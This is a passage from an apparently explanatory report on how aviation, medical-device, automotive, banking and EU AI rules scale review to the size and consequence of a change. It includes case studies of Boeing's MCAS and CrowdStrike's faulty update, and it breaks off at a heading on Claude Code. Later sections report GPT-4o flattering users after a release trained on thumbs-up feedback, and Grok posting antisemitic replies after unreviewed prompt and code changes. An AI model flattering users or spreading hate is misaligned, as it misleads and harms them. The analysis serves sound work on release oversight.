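Suppose the retrained model detects 89.5% of the test cases. With 1,000 cases, the lower bound is 87.9% and the change passes, but with 200 cases, the bound is 85.9% and the change fails. The manufacturer could not then widen the margin to 5 points, because the FDA authorized the margin before anyone saw the results.

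The comparison is with the original device, not the latest version, so small losses cannot add up over several updates. Similarly, a competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must by law compare it with the version the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan.

In a second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate as before, but it can now also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this. It needs a new submission, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places:

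| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for clinicians | Support for two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Support for a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
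| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining that raises sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | A new function that finds collapsed lungs on the same images |

The patient version of the skin-lesion software might run the same analysis, but it needs review because patients would act on the result without a clinician, which changes the consequences of an error. In the ventilator example, the planned change stayed the same and only the testing method differed.

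Change plans suit devices like these because each has a narrow output that the manufacturer can score. A language model is harder to cover because a change can affect behaviors the plan doesn't measure. For example, the clinic's plan might allow shorter replies as long as the assistant still sent enough urgent cases to the hospital. An edit could pass that test and still make the assistant worse at something else. The fine-tuning experiments discussed earlier found side effects of this kind. A plan for a language model would need acceptance criteria for many more behaviors, or a much tighter limit on what the manufacturer may change.

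The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed set of results. In August, the agency sought views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterward in a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two scales, which measure how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports using both. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

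### Minor and major changes to aircraft

American and European aviation rules classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect its airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A manufacturer can usually make a minor change under a procedure the regulator has already accepted. For a major change, it must show that the altered aircraft meets the rules and get the change approved. If a major change is significant enough to alter the basis of the original approval, the manufacturer may have to meet the latest safety standards instead of the ones that applied when the aircraft was new.

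This definition depends on the effect of the change, but for software the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also considers the software's level, which depends on the consequences of failure. Its guidance covers software whose failure would be classed as Major or worse. Any change to the executable code of Level A or B software counts as a major change, unless it only alters a parameter within a range the manufacturer has already verified. At Level C, a change counts as major if it is deep, such as re-engineering the program for a new processor. Moving software up to or down from Level A, B or C is also a major change.

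Editing one line of Level A flight-control code is a major change, while the same edit to a Level D program may be minor. In Europe, a company with an approved design organization can classify changes itself and approve the minor ones. The regulator supervises the company's procedures rather than examining each minor change.

These rules would cover retraining a model as they cover any other design change. Showing that the model is safe is difficult because engineers can't trace its weights to requirements. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. SAE, an American standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write a development standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983 or ED-324). The group planned the first edition for models that finish learning before they enter service.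 If a model kept learning in flight, its design would keep changing, with no point at which anyone could classify the change.

### Software updates and recalls for cars

Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including the EU's members and Japan, require carmakers to run an approved system for managing software updates. The system's approval lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker must assess whether it affects a feature covered by the approval for that type of vehicle, such as the steering or brakes. If it does, the carmaker has to ask the authority whether the vehicle approval needs extending or replacing. If it doesn't, the carmaker records its reasoning and can release the update.

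A new music player would normally not involve the authority, but a revised lane-keeping function would. The regulation also has some safeguards for the update itself. For example, if an over-the-air installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. But the regulation has no scale of severity, so the review starts with the same question for an update that slightly improves the brakes as for one that could disable them.

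The United States does not apply Regulation 156. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after a problem appears. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and fix it for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. These rules cover driving software as well as physical parts such as airbags.

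In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 of its robotaxis because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses with their lights flashing and stop signs out. The company had already installed corrected software on the cars by mid-November, so the recall mostly recorded an earlier change. NHTSA had not approved the new driving behavior before the cars started using it. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more illegal passes after the update. The case shows a gap in the recall system, which requires the manufacturer to provide a remedy but doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm that it works before the cars use it.

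### How banks scale validation to materiality

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold in reserve and which payments look suspicious. American banks followed guidance called SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mostly about matching effort to risk, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

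The bank rates each model's *materiality* based on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, which the bank has to judge, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only have to list it and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous testing, validation and oversight.

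Suppose a bank uses one model to price a $12 billion mortgage portfolio and another to predict how many customers will visit each branch. A small coding change to the first should get more validation than a complete rewrite of the second. Materiality can also change while the model stays the same. If the bank used a third model for $50 million of car loans and then expanded that business to $5 billion, it should review the model again. The regulators also ask banks to assess models together, since several small ones may depend on the same assumption and fail at the same time.

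The regulators list the frequency and scope of changes to a model among the factors that affect when and how often a bank validates it. They also advise more analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent, it can start using the model before validation and limit its use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

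The guidance is looser about independence than the aviation software standard. The regulators want validation done by objective experts with enough standing to force changes, but they add that its quality depends on its rigor, not on how the bank organizes its departments. A bank could use this flexibility well, but it could also leave validation with people who answer to the model's owner.

Materiality is also narrower than the consequences of deployment, because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly rejected a few hundred applicants for small loans could do them lasting harm while barely affecting the bank's accounts. Its exposure would be low, so only a judgment about its purpose or a separate fair-lending law would bring it more scrutiny.

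The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A footnote excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. Ordinary machine-learning models, such as a system that scores loan applications, remain covered. Banks have to rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin the same day as the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which said that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

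In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI systems, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order changed the government's term for AI. Under the framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. A system's classification may depend on those consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system to act, and how closely people oversee it. It is not based on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

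Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, adds that a bank may reassess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The factors include reversibility, the effect on customers and the system's permissions, so harm to applicants counts for more in the framework than in the April guidance. But the framework uses "may" and "could" throughout and creates no new expectations for banks, so a bank that skipped the reassessment would not break any rule in it.

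*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Examiners may use this material but do not have to.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. Its high-risk group includes systems for screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, grading students and helping to run critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A company can argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but the company must document the argument. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own safety laws.

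Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test does not use the one-third computing threshold for general-purpose models.

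Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its first assessment describes a plan to retrain the model every three months on new applications and sets limits on how much accuracy may change. Retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the company adapts the software to recommend which employees to dismiss, it has changed the purpose and needs a new assessment, even if the model stays the same. A customer that made such a change would take on the provider's duties.

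The plan for retraining resembles an FDA change plan but gets less outside checking. The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas for most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The company that wants freedom to change its system therefore also decides whether its plan is good enough.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. With some exceptions for public authorities, a system already on the market by then will come under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason not to improve an old system that needs it.

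### Consequence, effect of the change, or both

| Rule | Who classifies first | What consequence decides | What the change decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Manufacturer | The safety class, and so the rigor | Which parts to check again |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturer | Which of two thresholds applies | Whether it crosses the threshold, unless an authorized plan covers it |
| EASA software changes | Approved company or regulator | The software level | Whether the change is minor or major |
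| UN Regulation 156 | Carmaker | Nothing directly | Whether it affects an approved feature |
| US vehicle recalls | Manufacturer or NHTSA | Whether there is a safety defect | Nothing before release |
| April 2026 bank guidance | Bank | Materiality, mainly in financial terms | When and how to validate again |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Whether the use is high-risk | Whether to repeat the assessment |

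Under IEC 62304 and the bank guidance, the review required depends mainly on how serious the consequences could be. Under Regulation 156, it depends on the effect of the change, which is tied to safety indirectly, through the list of features that regulators chose to approve. American recalls are based on danger, but they happen only once the software is on the road. The FDA, EASA and the AI Act use consequences to decide how strict the review should be and the change itself to decide whether a new review is needed.

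None of these rules depends on size alone. EASA's comes closest because it tests whether a change to Level C code is deep, but it drops that test for the two levels where failures are most dangerous and treats almost any edit to their code as major. An AI developer could likewise review small edits to a recipe assistant less closely, but disregard the size of an edit when reviewing a triage assistant.

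The sectors also share a weakness, because an outside reviewer usually sees a change before release only if the company has decided it is important enough to report. The exceptions are changes made under a plan the FDA has authorized and changes that a regulator, not the company, classifies.

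## Misclassified changes in aircraft and security software

A company that classifies its own changes will sometimes misclassify one, and outsiders may not look closely until something fails. *Misclassification* means placing a change or a system in a lower or higher tier than its consequences warrant. Investigators have documented two cases in detail. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Both companies had stricter procedures for dangerous changes but did not apply them in these cases.

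### How Boeing rated MCAS

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines that sit higher and further forward. The engines tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

Boeing dealt with this by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. It was active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor near the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only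 one on each flight.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing chose this rating because it assumed that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, correct it at once without unusual skill or strength, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it kept moving.

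In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities traced the assumed response time to FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allowed one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it 1.08 degrees, a change Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. The reviewers found no studies to support the four seconds. Test pilots know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to respond even to faults they expected.

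Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the simulated stabilizer directly, without simulating the fault that might cause the movement. A false sensor reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect the pilots.

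One of Boeing's own results contradicted its assumptions about pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the result in internal documents but did not tell the FAA, since no rule specifically required it to. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the two technical reviews separately reached the same criticism of Boeing's assumptions.

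The crashes showed that the assumption was far off. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to counter the push about three seconds after it stopped, roughly 12 seconds after it started, and only partly corrected it.

Boeing also relied on the aircraft rarely being in danger. An MCAS failure that it rated "hazardous", one class above major, had to have a probability of one in 10 million or less. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in 1,000, a figure for how often the aircraft would be in certain parts of its flight range, so the system itself needed a failure probability of only one in 10,000. Carmakers openly include exposure to danger in their ratings, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review considered the one-in-1,000 figure a tool for choosing flight tests and thought Boeing should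 not have used it this way.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and for conditions that airline flights do not normally meet. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

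The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would reach the old limit in about two seconds, before Boeing expected the pilots to respond. Reaching the new limit would take about nine seconds, so how far the stabilizer moved now depended on how quickly the pilots acted.

Investigators describe Boeing's reassessment differently. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator and Boeing kept the rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the MCAS requirements after the one that covered only high speeds. Both accounts can be true, because a simulator session that left out the alerts could easily confirm the old rating without anyone redoing the analysis behind it.

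Boeing did not revise the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it regarded high speed as the critical case. It also judged that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each before the next. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few.

Another part of the analysis obscured the danger of a single faulty sensor. Boeing had already rated a worse combination, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading, as catastrophic, so it did not update that analysis when it added MCAS. But one false reading was now enough to activate MCAS, and a single fault is much more likely than two together.

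### An extension of an existing system

Boeing's description of MCAS also affected how much attention it got. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed the risk that calling it a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabilizer automatically. The House committee found that Boeing wanted to avoid extra costs and to let pilots of the older 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training.

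Boeing disputes that it hid MCAS. It said its staff had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had described it as new. It also said it had told regulators many times about the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the revised function during flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators and that the function was technically part of speed trim, but it objected to how Boeing presented it.

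The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports part of this complaint. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed function, and information about MCAS was spread across documents that went to separate groups. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. But the tanker's version read at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column.

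The FAA initially kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses related to MCAS. In the last few months before certification, it delegated both approvals to Boeing employees who had authority to act for the agency. The reviewers believed that Boeing would probably have made the design safer if the FAA had been more involved.

### What the rating caused

The rating let Boeing build a system that one failed sensor could set off. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the rating was too low to require redundant features, such as reading both sensors. A rating of "catastrophic" would have made a single-sensor design very hard to justify, and comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both false activations. Stricter checking of the code alone would have helped less, because the software responded to the false readings as Boeing had designed it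 to.

Other decisions made the fault harder to handle. On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Of the three flights that the NTSB examined, this was the only one on which the pilots saved the aircraft.

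Most of this happened within the rules. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for modified aircraft, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in Boeing's information but no violations.

The FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as separate safety issues in its summary of the aircraft's review. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and to leave the pilots enough control to override it. An independent team also evaluated the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

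A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to make manufacturers update their safety assessments after further significant design changes and use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The Act restricts the delegation of critical safety findings until the FAA has checked their assumptions about human behavior.

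In 2024, the FAA revised its main system-safety rule for airliners, adopting ideas that an advisory group proposed in 2001 and that the 2019 reviewers urged it to implement. It also began requiring manufacturers to run safety management systems. These changes address the failures in the MCAS case fairly directly, but someone still has to decide which design changes are significant.

### CrowdStrike's two release paths

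CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. In one, the company ran automated and manual tests on new program code, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

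Files called Rapid Response Content went through a shorter release process. They contain patterns of suspicious behavior for the sensor to look for, and CrowdStrike wanted to send them out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. The company classified them as configuration data. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then released it without a staged rollout. The version settings did not cover these files, so a hospital that deliberately kept its sensors a version behind could still receive a new file immediately.

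CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in code the company released in February 2024 for a new kind of pattern. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the patterns in the tests and in the first four releases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it.

On July 19, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a specific value in that field. The validator approved the pattern because the validator also expected 21 inputs. The sensors then tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

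CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Some could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so staff had to fix them by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

### Faults in the code and faults in the release

CrowdStrike listed six problems, and only some of them came from the lighter path.

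| Problem | Where it arose | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| The definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied 20 | Program code | Checks the number when it builds the program |
| The sensor did not check that a field existed before reading it | Program code | Added the check |
| Tests accepted any value in the last field | Testing of program code | Tests every field with a specific value |
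| The validator relied on the incorrect number of fields | Content release | Added checks to the validator |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new pattern on a sensor | Content release | Tests every new pattern |
| Customers received the file without a staged release | Content release | Releases patterns in stages |

The original bug got through the stricter process, which already included several kinds of tests and a staged release. Putting the July file through the same process would almost certainly have exposed the bug, though it would not have removed it from the sensors. The crash came the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of routine notification, so one test machine could have been enough to reveal the problem. If CrowdStrike had instead released the file to 1% of the affected machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them rather than 8.5 million.

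The company had trusted its earlier tests, the validator and the success of four previous releases. Four successes are weak evidence, since Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has always succeeded gives the fifth release a one-in-six chance of trouble even if it resembles the others. The fifth release also differed from the others because it used a field that they had not used.

CrowdStrike denied reports that it had bypassed any kernel-related process. Microsoft's certification program tests each new version of the sensor with the latest content files, and CrowdStrike said it had certified every version. That fairly answers the accusation, but certification could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote afterward. The company also said, correctly, that the file was data and not code, but that would not have exempted it from verification under DO-178C.

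CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small group first, collects data on how they affect the machines, and either widens the release or withdraws them. Customers can choose when and where to install them, but those in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack. A short wait seems worthwhile for most updates, since a faulty file can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to stop.

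### How dangerous changes end up with light reviews

Both companies relied on a protection they had not tested in the conditions where they needed it. Boeing had not tested pilots with all the alerts sounding, and CrowdStrike's validator compared new files with a definition instead of running them on a sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, to see whether it could be catastrophic. An AI developer could similarly check any moderate rating that depends on a person catching the system's mistakes.

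A rating can also stay the same after the facts behind it have changed. Boeing's rating of MCAS depended on how fast the aircraft would be flying and how far it could move the stabilizer, and the 2016 redesign changed both. A company could list such facts with each rating, as R-BED does for test evidence, and rate the system again when one changes. For a refund agent, the list might include the maximum refund and the number of cases a clerk checks.

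The list should include unchanged parts that a change depends on. The FAA's rule for modified aircraft covered the changes and whatever they affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, but MCAS depended on them. The reviewers recommended that the FAA also look at "areas affecting a change". Similarly, when a developer connects an unchanged model to a payment tool, the list should include the model, because the tool's use now depends on it.

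Classifying a change by type can mislead reviewers even when the classification is correct. MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and CrowdStrike's file was configuration data. Neither description indicates how much damage the change could do. A company can use such categories to sort routine work, but it should first ask what would happen if the new function or file behaved as badly as possible.

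Pressure to avoid the more expensive tier makes these problems worse. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who certified work for the FAA. They recommended that these employees be able to contact the agency's experts directly without fear of reprisal, and that safety assessment be independent of design. They also questioned whether the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had enough staff, since it had 45 people and Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500.

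CrowdStrike's published account does not suggest that anyone chose the lighter path to save money, and sending out protection quickly had a safety benefit. Boeing had much more to gain from a low classification, because a higher one could have meant simulator training for pilots at every airline that bought the aircraft. Smaller steps between tiers would reduce the temptation to classify a change too low, but would also create more boundaries to argue about.

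## Misclassified changes in deployed AI models

AI developers have also released changes after weaker checks than the possible harm warranted. Nobody has investigated these cases as thoroughly as MCAS. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts, but these are detailed enough to reconstruct the review decisions behind several releases.

### GPT-4o's checks before release

The April 2025 update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users combined several intended improvements, including better use of their feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI treated the combination as a regular update to personality and helpfulness, and put the finished model through four main checks.

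| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trials by expert staff | Whether the model felt helpful and followed the company's principles | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
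| A trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to win approval by flattering people or agreeing with them. OpenAI's published principles for its models included avoiding sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI tested for deception and made-up answers, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a release, so even a poor sycophancy score might not have stopped the update.

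OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Staff watched early results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as expected. The rollback took until about Tuesday, so the update was live for roughly five days.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected reports that, during that time, the model endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication and, after an hour's conversation, insisted that another user was a divine messenger. The reports do not show how often the model gave such replies, but they show why flattery can be more than a matter of style.

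OpenAI later recognized that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its safety work. This is a fairly clear case of misclassification, because the new use had increased the possible harm from a flattering answer and OpenAI had not updated its review to match.

Afterward, OpenAI said that behavior problems, including problems with personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had described its fixes only in general terms and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the update and what score it had needed to pass.

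### How separately approved changes can interact

In OpenAI's early assessment, each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give a reply a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

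An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each reply by combining a main quality signal with a user approval signal. An honest reply gets 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.9. Approval starts with 20% of the weight, and two planned changes would each raise that by 15 percentage points.

| Changes made | Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
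|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Either one alone | 35% | 0.63 | 0.575 |
| Both | 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A team that tested either change alone would find that training still favored the honest reply, but with both changes, training would favor flattery. The team behind each change could have done careful work and reported its results accurately.

Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten changes can combine in 1,023 ways. But a developer normally releases only one combination, so it can run the full set of tests on that one. If the result is bad, staff can remove one change at a time to look for the cause, a method called *ablation*.

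OpenAI evaluated the combined model but had no test for sycophancy, so a rule requiring developers to test the final combination would not have prevented this failure by itself.

### When testers and metrics disagree

Some expert testers had doubts about the update before its release, but the automated tests and the user trial looked good. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

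The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used to train the model. A model trained to earn approval should get good ratings whether its answers are better or just more flattering, so good ratings gave little reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

Still, a company that abandoned an update whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. In this case, some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, and people often dislike a new style at first. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavior problem, and testers doubt 60% of those and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would doubt 30 with a serious problem and 190 sound ones, so an update they doubted would have about a 14% chance of a serious problem.

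That is too low to justify scrapping the update, but high enough to justify delaying it for a few days while staff find out what the testers noticed. For example, they could show the model a business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the replies. OpenAI's principles already required the factual parts of an answer to stay the same however the user phrased the question. Georgetown Law also noted that researchers had published datasets for measuring sycophancy, which OpenAI could have used.

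A review process could make this pause automatic. If an experienced tester raised a doubt that no existing test addressed, the release would wait until someone had written a test for it or a named manager had accepted the risk in writing. The more users a product has, the longer the company should be prepared to wait. For a product as widely used as ChatGPT, a few days' delay would have been minor compared with what followed.

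Georgetown Law also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that April. More time might have helped the testers explain what bothered them, but running the same tests for longer would not have measured sycophancy.

### Grok and instructions that arrived outside review

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The South Africa replies stopped within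 a few hours of attracting attention.

xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review process, and did not name the person. This was evasion, not misclassification. Nobody placed the edit in too low a tier, because nobody submitted it for review at all, and better definitions of the tiers would have made no difference. The remedy is a technical control that refuses any edit to the live prompt without a recorded approval from someone else.

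The May incident was at least the second such episode that year. In February, users found that a prompt change had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. After the May incident, the company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

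Less than two months later, instructions reached Grok by a different route, a code update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning code that ran before the model received its input. The update restored old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies.

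xAI looked for the cause by ablation and identified three lines. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

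An instruction to match someone's tone can be fairly harmless, and OpenAI had used a similar one in ChatGPT's prompt. The risk in Grok's case came largely from the setting, because the chatbot replied publicly to strangers' posts, some of them extremist. A reviewer who considered only the instruction's wording would have underestimated the risk.

xAI did not disclose how it had reviewed the July update. If staff treated it as ordinary code, they may have checked that the program ran without looking at which instructions reached the model. The controls xAI promised in May were mainly for people who edited the prompt, so an engineer could have followed them and still changed the instructions through the code. Publishing a prompt also gives outsiders little protection if other software can add text to it later.

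A simple check would cover both routes. Before any release, a program could assemble the complete text the model will receive in a few typical conversations and compare it with the text from the current version. Any difference in the instructions would count as a prompt change, whichever team or file it came from. In July, this comparison would probably have shown the old lines before any user saw their effects.

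xAI's monitoring also worked more slowly than its May promises suggested. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, some hours after the update, but the chatbot stayed online until about 3 p.m. The previous version had been running the day before, so xAI could reasonably have rolled back immediately while engineers looked for the exact lines responsible. Afterward, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

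### Three changes to Claude Code

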